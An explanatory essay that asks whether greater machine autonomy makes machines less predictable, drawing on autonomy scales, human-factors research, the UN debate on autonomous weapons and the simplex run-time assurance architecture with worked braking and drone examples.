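# Does greater autonomy make machines less predictable?

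## What the question asks

In engineering, autonomy is the extent to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them. A household thermostat has some autonomy. Aircraft on autopilot, driverless cars and software agents built on language models have more, in different ways. The agents, for example, pursue a task over many steps without a person confirming each one. People who certify, insure or work beside such machines want to know what the machines will do, and many of them suspect that greater autonomy by itself makes a machine harder to predict.

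One of the two main views is that greater autonomy unavoidably makes machines less predictable, because people can't know in advance what they no longer decide. The other is that predictability depends on how engineers design the machine, and that a machine acting alone can be as predictable as one that waits for orders. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the meanings of "autonomy" and "predictable," which are both unclear. *Mystery Machines*, a 2020 announcement by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research of a study on military AI, noted significant ambiguity over what "predictable" means for an intelligent system.

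### Autonomy is more than one thing

Most attempts to measure autonomy rank machines on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, designed for remotely operated undersea vehicles, has ten levels. An international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, has six, from no automation to full automation. Designers still find such scales useful. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) present levels of automation as part of a shared language for people who build systems together.

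A machine can gain autonomy in several ways, which complicates the question. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, compares a machine to a subordinate and identifies three separate ways a supervisor can give it more autonomy. The first is to set a more abstract task. "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more open than an instruction to book a particular kind of flight on a particular website, with a car and a hotel. The second is to give the subordinate more authority, so that it delivers a finished itinerary with tickets without clearing each booking first. The third is to give it control of more resources, such as a credit line for $5,000 decisions when anything over $100 used to need a signature.

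Miller points out that Sheridan's ladder measures only authority. Authority itself has many grades. At the highest, the machine acts without having to report to anyone. At successively lower grades, it must report afterwards, the supervisor may step in, or the supervisor must approve each plan first. Lower still, the machine may only recommend, or only comment while a person does the work. The grade can also change from one part of a job to the next. A drone on its way to photograph a target might need approval to take off, fly the route on full authority and only recommend how to take the picture, so it would have no single level of autonomy for the whole job.

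A thermostat has full authority over one very concrete task and one boiler. A planning assistant might have an extremely abstract task and no authority to act without a signature. Miller's scheme gives no reason to rank either as more autonomous, and it is hard to see what such a ranking would mean. One machine is clearly more autonomous than another only when it has at least as much as the other on all three dimensions and more on at least one.

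Ladders of autonomy also tend not to separate what a machine can do from what people let it do. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call the ability self-sufficiency and the freedom self-directedness. NASA's early Mars rovers had more of the ability than the freedom, since a large team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. Bradshaw and colleagues also quote a 2012 task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy because a mission consists of many functions that people and computers can divide differently at any given time.

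Autonomy can mean freedom from human direction, which developers can set separately from an agent's ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that sorts agents by the user's role, from operator down to observer, gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs all day in the background unsupervised, it has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little.

Other definitions make unpredictability part of autonomy, so more autonomy means less predictability by definition. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) grades "technical autonomy" by whether people can trace how a system gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system learns, and whether it draws on outside data or other systems. A simple calculator is on the lowest level. By the third level, the same input need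 not give the same output, and the paper describes the system as "not predictable". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses an extended version of the same scale, with a top level for systems that modify or copy themselves.

Simmler and Frischknecht also have a second axis, automation, which runs from a machine that offers suggestions to one that acts without informing anybody. It is close to what Miller calls authority. A self-driving car is at the top of this axis, but they note that it may still be fully determined, with given information always leading to the same predefined output. Whether machines higher on this axis are less predictable is therefore still an open question, and this is the axis that matters to someone deciding whether to give a machine control.

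### Three kinds of prediction

Exact predictability means knowing the machine's next action, as with a thermostat. Bounded predictability means knowing a set of actions the machine will stay within, but not which one it will take, as with a chess program that makes only legal moves. Statistical predictability means knowing how often an outcome occurs, as with rolls of a die. A machine can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

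Suppose a thermostat turns the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Anyone who knows those settings can predict exactly how it will respond to a change in temperature. But nobody can say in December how many hours the boiler will run in January, because that depends on the weather. Arguments about predictability often confuse knowing how a machine responds to its input with forecasting the input itself.

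Grandmasters cannot predict every move of a strong chess program, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as the program. But if the software rejects illegal moves, a spectator can be sure that every move will be legal without knowing how the program evaluates positions. In the opening position, for example, a program playing White will choose one of exactly twenty moves. This limit holds even when nobody can foresee the move, including in new positions, where there are no past frequencies to go by.

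Nobody can predict the next roll of a die, but over a long run each face comes up about one time in six. The results are also bounded between one and six, though this bound rules out nothing the die could physically do. Every machine stays within what it is physically able to do. A bound is useful only if it rules out some of those possibilities, and an engineer who offers one should say which.

Someone who can predict a machine's next action exactly can also bound what it might do, because the set of possible actions has only one member. Otherwise, one kind of predictability implies little about the others. For example, an insurer may predict fairly accurately how many houses in a city will burn next year but be unable to rule out a fire in any particular house. Statistical predictions like this also hold only while the conditions behind them stay roughly the same.

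### Predictable to whom?

How predictable a machine is depends on who is predicting it. Somebody who knows a thermostat's settings can predict exactly what it will do, while a guest who has never seen the dial can only guess. The engineers of a driverless car can replay its logs and run it in simulation, a regular passenger knows it from past rides, and a pedestrian at a crossing has a second or two and sees only the outside. A guarantee recorded only in the designer's files may be valid, but it does not help the pedestrian. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that designers can specify a level of autonomy, but operators and observers in the field have no way to measure it, and the machine may behave more or less autonomously than specified. Bradshaw and colleagues complain of "strong silent automation", machines that do their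 work competently but give the people around them no sign of what they will do next.

Much of the difference between these observers comes from what they have had the chance to learn, and more observation would narrow it. The questionnaire in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) distinguishes this *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something one could know, from *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system itself. More observation cannot remove aleatory uncertainty, since a person can understand a die perfectly and still not know the next roll. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7. "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves" concerns epistemic uncertainty, and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" concerns aleatory uncertainty. Two other statements cover *effective* predictability,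 the user's overall sense of being able to tell what the system will do. In a test with 200 people, scores on the three parts correlated at about 0.9, so respondents hardly separated them.

The scale measures how predictable people feel a system is, and a second experiment with another 200 people compared that feeling with how well they could predict the system's decisions. The system labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. Participants saw twenty of its decisions and then guessed what it would decide about new sentences. Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores for some participants. The noise made people's guesses clearly worse but had no detectable effect on how predictable they found the system. People who saw the important words in a heatmap rated the system as more predictable than people who saw the same information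 in a bar chart, but guessed no better.

The groups were small, with 25 people at each level of noise, and the classifier was deliberately simple. The authors suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review sounded positive. The plain correlation between ratings and correct guesses was only 0.05, but a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships found a moderate link, so the ratings were somewhat informative. Even so, a user's testimony that a machine is predictable seems to be weak evidence that it is, and there seems to be no reason to trust testimony that a machine is unpredictable any more.

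### Predictable is not the same as safe

A landmine acts without anyone's approval, and it is dangerous even though everybody knows what it will do when someone steps on it. A die is unpredictable but harmless. Bounded predictability contributes to safety only when the set of possible outcomes excludes the harmful ones, and somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

Gipiškis and colleagues write that the risks of autonomous AI systems increase with their level of autonomy. This claim is about harm, and it could be true even if every action the machines took were foreseeable. They also describe the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse of the US stock market that arose partly from interactions among trading algorithms that were each working as intended. Predicting each machine separately may therefore not be enough to predict what several do together, so a claim about predictability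 should say what it covers.

### What would settle it

The strict claim is roughly that, of any two machines doing the same job in the same conditions, the one with more autonomy is less predictable to the same observer and in the same sense of the word. If *A* stands for autonomy and *P* for predictability, then for every such pair, *A*(*M*₂) > *A*(*M*₁) implies *P*(*M*₂) < *P*(*M*₁). Because the claim covers every pair, a single sound counterexample would disprove it.

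A home thermostat may be a counterexample to the strict claim that greater autonomy always makes a machine less predictable. If a tenant who used to switch the boiler by hand leaves it to a thermostat, the heating gains autonomy. It also becomes more predictable to a neighbour who knows the thermostat's settings and the temperature in the flat. The neighbour can now tell whether the boiler is about to come on, which was impossible when that depended on the tenant's mood. A defender of the strict claim can answer that anyone who knew the position of the switch could always predict the boiler, and that the unpredictable part was the tenant. Whether the example succeeds depends on whether the person who gives the orders counts as part of the system. Including the tenant is natural for the neighbour, who only cares when the pipes will be warm, but not for the tenant, who has arguably lost a little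 predictability because they now have to check the thermometer to know what the boiler will do.

If the thermostat example is sound, it is enough to refute the claim that greater autonomy necessarily makes machines less predictable. It will not reassure anyone who worries about driverless cars, because a thermostat's task is easy. The more interesting counterexamples are machines that do hard, useful work under a limit they cannot break. A standard way to attempt this is the simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller takes over whenever a capable but unverified one is about to cross the limit. If this works, it refutes the strict claim for bounded predictability but not for exact predictability, so both camps could be right about different kinds of predictability.

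The design view also has a weaker and a stronger version. One good example is enough to establish the weaker version, that a more autonomous machine can be just as predictable. The stronger version, that good design can always make it so, is as sweeping as the claim it opposes, and a single task for which no useful bound exists would refute it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent. That supports neither version by itself, since choosing more autonomy may still reduce predictability every time.

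One autonomous machine with well-bounded behavior does not refute the claim that greater autonomy usually makes machines less predictable. Testing that claim requires evidence from many systems, and such evidence is hard to interpret because people tend to grant autonomy to machines they can already predict. NASA, for example, limited its rovers' autonomy because it did not fully trust them to act alone. A survey of machines in service would therefore find many that are both autonomous and predictable, and it would miss those whose owners did not trust them enough to give them autonomy.

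## Why more autonomy might make a machine harder to predict

### Delegated choices

A supervisor who delegates a decision to a machine no longer knows in advance what the decision will be. Some loss of predictability seems inherent in the purpose of delegating. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that if automation is to save people any mental work, they usually cannot be aware of everything it is doing and why. For example, to work out beforehand which route each of forty delivery robots would take, a dispatcher would have to do the robots' planning for them.

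Danks (2017) argues in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* that, under every definition of autonomy, autonomous systems make substantive decisions and plans of their own and "thereby can act differently than expected." Danks adds that people give machines autonomy partly to get such surprises. The example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was the right one, though no human player would have made it.

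AlphaGo's move surprised people because the program evaluated positions differently from them, and in this case better. Its authority to make moves without approval had little to do with the surprise. If the rules had required an engineer to approve each move, the program would have proposed the same one, and the engineer would have been as surprised as everyone else.

A supervisor who must approve a machine's plan reads it first, and can then predict the machine's next steps exactly for as long as it keeps to the plan. But the machine could give the same notice by announcing its plan and carrying it out without waiting for approval. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, recommend that autonomous systems communicate their plans and present intentions, much as cars do with turn signals and brake lights.

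If a supervisor rejects every flight plan that crosses a school, the aircraft will stay away from schools. Removing the supervisor removes that assurance, unless someone has already written the rule into the aircraft's instructions. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five ways to instruct a machine that will act without close direction: give it a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, or a policy that ranks outcomes from better to worse. Each method restricts only some of the machine's choices.

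Miller's team built a prototype of this for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator selects a type of mission, such as "Airfield Denial", and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software works out the rest, and as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who stops there cannot predict the exact route but knows it will include those four locations, which is a useful bound. If no plan can meet the conditions, the software reports that. Operators could not yet state prohibitions, such as a valley to avoid, though Miller expected this to need only a modest change.

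A machine also becomes harder to predict the longer it acts between approvals, and this uncertainty does come from autonomy itself. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second is within 200 metres of its last known position after ten seconds, but after ten minutes it could be anywhere within 12 kilometres. The area to search is 3,600 times larger, because it grows with the square of the time. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count long range and long missions among the features that make an autonomous weapon hazardous, partly because distant operators know less about the situation. They also list measures that reduce the danger, including remote deactivation, limits on operating time and geofencing, which is software that keeps a machine inside a mapped area. If the fence works, a drone confined to a circle 500 metres in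 radius will still be inside it after ten minutes, even if nobody has been monitoring it.

### Machines that adapt to people

Teammates rely on being able to predict each other. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a National Academies chapter on how people and machines make decisions together, warns that making automation more adaptable may make it less predictable. An operator who works with a fixed machine has to learn only one set of behaviors. If the machine also learns the operator's habits and changes its behavior to suit them, what the operator learned last month may no longer apply.

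A machine may also be harder to predict if it can change how much of the job it does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes automation that sets its own level of control from automation whose level the operator sets. Operators who set the level can anticipate a change and prepare for it. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the report cites, found that letting operators set the level generally gave better performance and lower workload, and that people preferred it, although there were few studies. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, also favour this approach, and propose that person and machine share a model of the tasks so that the person can delegate in as much detail as the situation requires. However, operators are sometimes too busy to change the level when they most need to.

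This is probably the best evidence that authority by itself can make a machine less predictable. If two machines have the same abilities, the one that can take over without asking is harder for its operator to anticipate. But much depends on what triggers the change. The National Academies mention triggers that range from fixed periods of time to physiological measurements of the operator. Even if neither system asks permission, a pilot can easily predict one that takes control every twenty minutes. It is much harder to predict one that takes control when a statistical model of the pilot's heart rate crosses a threshold, since pilots do not normally know their own heart rate.

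### Conditions nobody can list

Marron and colleagues give several reasons why engineers cannot list everything an autonomous machine will encounter. People will invent new objects after the machine is in service. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Customers will use the machine in places the developers have never seen, and attackers will look for situations that nobody prepared for. Even the conditions developers know about can combine in too many ways to check.

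The number of situations to test grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can vary. Suppose a delivery robot's surroundings could be fully described by 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether a dog is nearby. These would form 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, and a simulator running a thousand tests per second could test them all in about twelve days. With 60 conditions, the same simulator would take about 36 million years.

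Human drivers also meet conditions that no one listed in advance. Marron and colleagues open their paper with a picture of motorists in Japan in 2011 making U-turns as a tsunami approaches. Presumably none of them had a procedure for this. A remotely driven car would have met the same wave, so autonomy does not create such conditions. But without a driver to improvise a response, an autonomous machine must rely on whatever its designers gave it.

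The paper proposes giving machines rules in abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for a particular machine. A car on a highway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop at once. An engineer could then predict how the machine would respond to an object that does not exist yet.

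A rule for confusing situations only works if the machine can detect them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The model might give its wrong answer with high confidence, and then the rule would not apply. Good results from earlier tests in forests would also be weak evidence of how accurate the model is in a desert.

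Some limits do not depend on recognising the situation, so people can rely on them without foreseeing the environment. A mechanical governor that caps a robot's speed at 6 kilometres per hour does so in all of the 2⁶⁰ combinations, and next to objects that nobody has invented yet, as long as the governor works. The cap does not help anyone predict where the robot will go, and it may make the robot too slow for some jobs.

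### Learning and complexity

A machine that keeps learning in service may stop behaving as it did when its engineers tested it. The ethicist Wallach (2016) made this argument to diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. Even in ordinary software, any bug fix or new feature can change behaviour in ways that only retesting will reveal. In a system that learns, each new task or strategy can have the same effect, and learning may also alter the algorithm that processes the information. Wallach concluded that it is impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning.

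A machine's ability to change its own programming is a serious objection to relying on statistics about its past behaviour. If a weapon hit the wrong target in two of a thousand trials and has since changed its programming, the 0.2 per cent error rate describes only the earlier version. The objection is weaker when another component limits what the machine can do, provided that the machine's learning cannot alter that component.

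Learning and autonomy can occur separately, though. A spam filter that only suggests labels can retrain itself every night, and a conventional autopilot may steer an aircraft for hours on code that has not changed in years. A system that learns in service also differs from one whose developers trained it and then froze it. The frozen system may be very hard to understand, but its past behaviour remains evidence about the same system.

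Wallach also argues that complex adaptive systems occasionally behave in unexpected ways, and that only exhaustive testing can establish whether a given system will. Blanchard and colleagues note that mathematicians have been proving formal limits on the prediction of artificial systems since the 1950s. One of the best known is Rice's theorem. Roughly, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never issuing a particular command. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or none has.

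The theorem holds whether or not a program waits for a human signature, so it gives no reason to think that autonomy is the problem. It also doesn't rule out proving things about a particular program. For example, it is easy to check that a one-line program that limits a valve to between 0 and 40 per cent open never requests 50. Engineers who want a guarantee can write programs that can be checked in this way, at least for the parts that matter most. Without such a part, the only sure limit is the one Blanchard and colleagues mention, which is what the hardware and software are capable of doing, and for a weapon that may include terrible things.

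### The debate on autonomous weapons

Wallach said that increasing autonomy, improving intelligence and machine learning can make a system more accurate at certain tasks but less predictable overall. Wallach grouped the three together, so the statement does not show what autonomy would do alone. Diplomats have had to consider whether law can separate predictable autonomous weapons from unpredictable ones, and Wallach wanted a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. On this argument, risk is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so a small chance of unexpected behaviour matters far more in a system that can launch a ballistic missile than in one that carries a machine gun.

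In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. More recently it has written that it wants new rules to keep only the least acceptable autonomous weapons out of use, not to outlaw them all. This position makes sense only if some autonomous weapons are predictable enough, because otherwise a ban on unpredictable ones would cover every autonomous weapon.

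It is not obvious how much unpredictability is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues argue that predictability is a spectrum and that neither extreme is likely in practice. They would weigh it together with other risks, so a highly unpredictable component might be acceptable if its effects were negligible. UNIDIR said in its 2020 announcement that it was also unclear how to measure or enforce an appropriate threshold.

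In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly renewed their call for a treaty to prohibit weapons that deliberately target human beings, as well as unpredictable weapons, defined as those whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The ban on targeting people does not depend on predictability, since a weapon could select human targets predictably. Under the definition of an unpredictable weapon, the same weapon could qualify in one situation and not in another, because a trained operator may foresee what an untrained one would not, and the outcome also depends on who walks into the area after launch. Experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that there was at that time no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans.

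The negotiations take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2024, a group of government experts under a Dutch chair has been revising a draft of what an agreement might contain. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported it a year later.

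The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 of them wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate for this. On 21 November, the conference agreed only on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate such weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

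### What tends to rise with autonomy

Autonomy often comes with complexity, learning and open environments, each of which can make even a machine without autonomy hard to predict. People tend to want machines to act alone where a human operator cannot easily be, such as on the sea floor or a battlefield with jammed radio links, and these places are often poorly mapped and full of surprises. Software that takes over an operator's work is more complex because it has to cover whatever the operator used to handle. Rules for recognising a pedestrian or a tank are also very difficult to write by hand, so developers train a model instead. Wallach considers learning essential if autonomous systems are to have even a modest awareness of their situation.

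These are good reasons to expect that more autonomous machines will usually, but not always, be less predictable. Designers can sometimes give a machine autonomy without the other features that make machines hard to predict. Many airports have driverless trains that run between terminals on a closed track. These trains start, stop and open their doors without anyone approving each action, yet passengers who know the timetable can predict them about as well as they could predict a train with a driver. By contrast, a neural network that advises doctors on X-rays may have no authority to act and still give an answer that nobody expected.

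A defender of the first view can reply that airport trains are a special case, and that people mostly want autonomy for jobs where there is no closed track. Danks similarly argues that self-driving cars are valuable because they can make decisions flexibly across diverse situations, and that this flexibility also makes them hard to trust. Designers can limit the machine's environment or stop it from learning, but either restriction makes it less useful. This seems to be the strongest argument for the first view, though its strength depends on how much less useful a given restriction makes the machine, which varies by task.

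### Surprises from simple machines and from people

Machines with little autonomy can also surprise their users. Airline pilots using computerised flight management systems often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next, even though it was following instructions they had entered themselves.

Machines are often hard to predict because the same input means different things in different modes. Suppose an autopilot has one dial for controlling a descent. In one mode, "3.3" means an angle of 3.3 degrees, and in another it means 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a descent of 3.3 degrees loses about 820 feet per minute. A pilot who intends to set the angle but is in the other mode will descend about four times as fast as intended. Both modes are simple, neither involves learning, and the pilot chose the setting and can overrule it at any time. An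 engineer who could see which mode was active would predict the descent correctly. A clearer display would help the pilot do the same without changing how much the autopilot may do on its own.

Other findings about operators support the first view. The National Academies describe an "automation conundrum", a term from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and to be able to take over when they need to. One reason is that people turn to other work when a machine seems to be working well. For example, an autopilot may compensate for ice on one wing without the crew noticing, until it can no longer correct for it. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble, with little idea of how it got there. The autopilot may have responded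 as its designers predicted, but it became less predictable to the crew because they stopped following what it was doing. Keeping the operator involved in the task improves awareness somewhat, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

The way machines fail can also make them harder to predict. The National Academies' chapter on team decision making notes that automated systems have tended to break down suddenly when overloaded, often without warning, whereas human performance usually deteriorates gradually. A passenger may notice a tired driver braking later and later, but software close to its limit may give no such sign unless its designers have provided one.

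The people whom autonomous machines replace are not fully predictable either. The same driver may stop at an amber light on Monday and speed up for it on Tuesday. A car that runs fixed software with no random element will make the same choice whenever it receives exactly the same sensor readings, and engineers can replay those readings to check, which they can't do with a human driver. For someone with access to the software, replacing the driver may therefore make the car easier to predict.

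Bystanders have no such access. Danks points out that people understand each other's reasons because they think in roughly similar ways. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down in case a child runs after it, and pedestrians expect them to. A self-driving car might treat the ball only as an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing. If it did this every time, its engineers could predict it perfectly, but it might still surprise pedestrians.

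## Bounding a controller with a monitor and a backup

The simplex architecture restricts a machine only when necessary, unlike a speed governor, which restricts a robot even where going faster would do no harm. A *monitor* checks each command from the unverified *primary controller*. If the command would lead to a state from which the machine might break a stated limit, the trusted *backup controller* takes over. Simplex is one form of *run-time assurance*, which means checking a controller while it operates and overriding it when it would break the limit.

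### From chip factories to drones

Simplex began as a way to install new control software on a running system without letting errors in the new software do damage. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described the method and demonstrated it on a process used in making semiconductors. Lui Sha, one of the paper's four authors, set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, describes the approach as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

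Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then confirms that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

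Simplex checks where a steering command would lead, because often nobody can say whether the command itself is right. Sha's rule is that a command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal control software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

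The method entered an aviation standard in 2017. The second edition of that standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021). Aviation authorities normally want evidence that each piece of software was developed to strict rules. Such evidence is hard to produce for machine learning, or for commercial products whose source code is unavailable. The standard allows developers to leave this software unverified if they add verified parts that keep the aircraft safe. It calls the unverified part the "complex function", which the first edition defined as software that may make an aircraft operate "in a manner that is difficult to predict".

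Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the verified parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. Designers must also go through all the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate and check that each has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions.

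New designs still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, uses it as the basis for supervising machines with learned components while they run.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall 30 metres away, and its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². To guarantee that it will not crash, an engineer first writes down the *constraint set*, which contains all states that break no rule at this moment. Here a state is the distance to the wall, *d*, and the speed towards it, *v*. The only rule is that *d* must not fall below zero.

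A car can obey the rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. At 25 m/s, the car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it needs 25²/(2 × 6), or about 52 metres, to stop. Even if it brakes immediately, it will hit the wall about a second and a half later at roughly 16 m/s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

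The next step is to choose a backup controller, which must bring the machine into a state where it can safely remain. For a car, that usually means standing still, so the car's backup can be a program that only brakes as hard as possible. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly in circles at a safe height. A spacecraft's backup might steer it into a safe orbit.

Once the backup is fixed, the engineer can work out the *safe set*: the states from which the backup can keep the machine inside the constraint set from now on. The car is in the safe set if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall:

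*v*²/(2 × 6) ≤ *d*, or equivalently *v* ≤ √(2 × 6 × *d*).

At 30 metres, the car may travel at up to √360, or about 19.0 m/s (68 km/h). At 10 metres, the limit is about 11 m/s. The safe set depends on the backup as well as the wall. If worn brakes could manage only 3 m/s², the limit at 30 metres would be 13.4 m/s.

Few machines have a safe set that can be written in one line of algebra. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which a computer simulates the backup from a given state. The state counts as safe if the simulated machine obeys the rule throughout and ends in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as standing still away from the wall. This is often much easier than calculating the whole safe set, but the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. If the program that plans the escape cannot find a new safe plan, the machine can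 follow the last one that passed the check.

The monitor then applies the test to every command. Suppose it does this ten times a second, and the car is 30 metres from the wall at 18 m/s when the primary controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would be 28.2 metres away at 18.3 m/s. The limit at that distance is 18.4 m/s, so the monitor allows the command. If the primary controller then repeats it, the monitor rejects it, because the car would be 26.3 metres away at 18.6 m/s, where the limit is 17.8 m/s. The monitor switches to the backup, which brakes. If the backup remains in control, the car stops about 28 centimetres from the wall.

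### Why the primary controller does not matter

The guarantee follows by induction. Let *S* be the safe set, and suppose the machine is in *S* at one check. The monitor accepts the next command only if it calculates that the machine will still be in *S* at the following check. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts and, by the definition of *S*, keeps the machine in *S*. A machine that starts in *S* therefore stays there, and since every state in *S* obeys the rule, the machine never breaks it.

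This argument assumes nothing about how the primary controller chooses commands. The controller could be an expert driver, a neural network or a program that picks numbers at random. An engineer can replace it with a newer version without repeating the proof. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

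The proof does assume a good deal about everything else:

- The machine has to start in the safe set. A monitor that someone turns on when the car is already doing 25 m/s at 30 metres cannot prevent the crash.
- The backup has to perform as well as the calculation assumes. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a car that begins braking at 19.0 m/s will hit the wall at about 11 m/s.
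- The monitor needs to know the machine's state and predict the next one correctly, despite imperfect sensors and outside disturbances.
- The monitor and the backup must act in time, since a late correct answer does not stop the car.
- The primary controller must be unable to interfere with them. If faulty software could overwrite the 6 in the monitor's formula with a 60, the monitor would allow 60 m/s at 30 metres.
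- The rule must cover the harm that people care about. A monitor that only measures the distance to the wall will let the car hit a cyclist in front of it.

Under this design, engineers have to verify the monitor and backup instead of the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues ask how the monitor itself can be checked. A second monitor would also need checking, and so on without end, so supporters of simplex keep the switching rule and the backup simple enough to verify directly. Direct verification is realistic for a program that brakes, but much less so for a monitor that has to recognise cyclists.

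### What NASA proved

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, checked the reasoning with a theorem prover, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The team, at NASA's Langley Research Center, proved that a simplex system will always obey its safety rule if three conditions hold:

1. At the start, the system obeys the rule, and either the monitor's test is satisfied or the system is in a state that the backup can handle.
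2. Whenever the primary controller runs under the monitor from a state that obeys the rule, the system continues to obey it. If the monitor's test then fails, the system is in a state that the backup can handle.
3. From any such state, the backup can run for as long as necessary without breaking the rule.

The team then applied this to a vehicle that must stop before a wall. They treated the primary controller as a black box and assumed only that its acceleration was positive and never exceeded a fixed maximum. While constructing the proof, they found that it required a limit on the time between checks. Their monitor tests only the vehicle's present state, so the vehicle may pass the test and cross the threshold a moment later. The threshold must therefore leave room for the distance the vehicle could travel before the next check. At 19 m/s with one check per second, that would be at least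 19 metres.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, added rules for returning control to the primary controller and applied the method to three drone problems. In one, an unverified program may fly a drone anywhere inside a circle. If the drone leaves the circle, the backup turns it back towards the centre. To keep the drone inside the permitted airspace, the designers need a ring around the circle as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its turning radius. For a drone that flies at up to 20 m/s, with two checks a second and a turning radius of 40 metres, the ring would be 90 metres wide.

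These proofs show that the rule holds for every system that meets the conditions, but not that any particular aircraft meets them. Neither paper addresses the many difficulties of using run-time assurance in industrial systems. The rule for recovering after a switch shows only that at least one possible run, not necessarily every run, brings the system back to a state in which the primary controller may resume.

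### Switching or correcting

Simplex replaces the primary controller's command with the backup's. The term *safety filter* generally refers to a method that instead changes an unsafe command as little as possible. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a 2026 comparison of such methods, uses the term more broadly to include switching to a backup.

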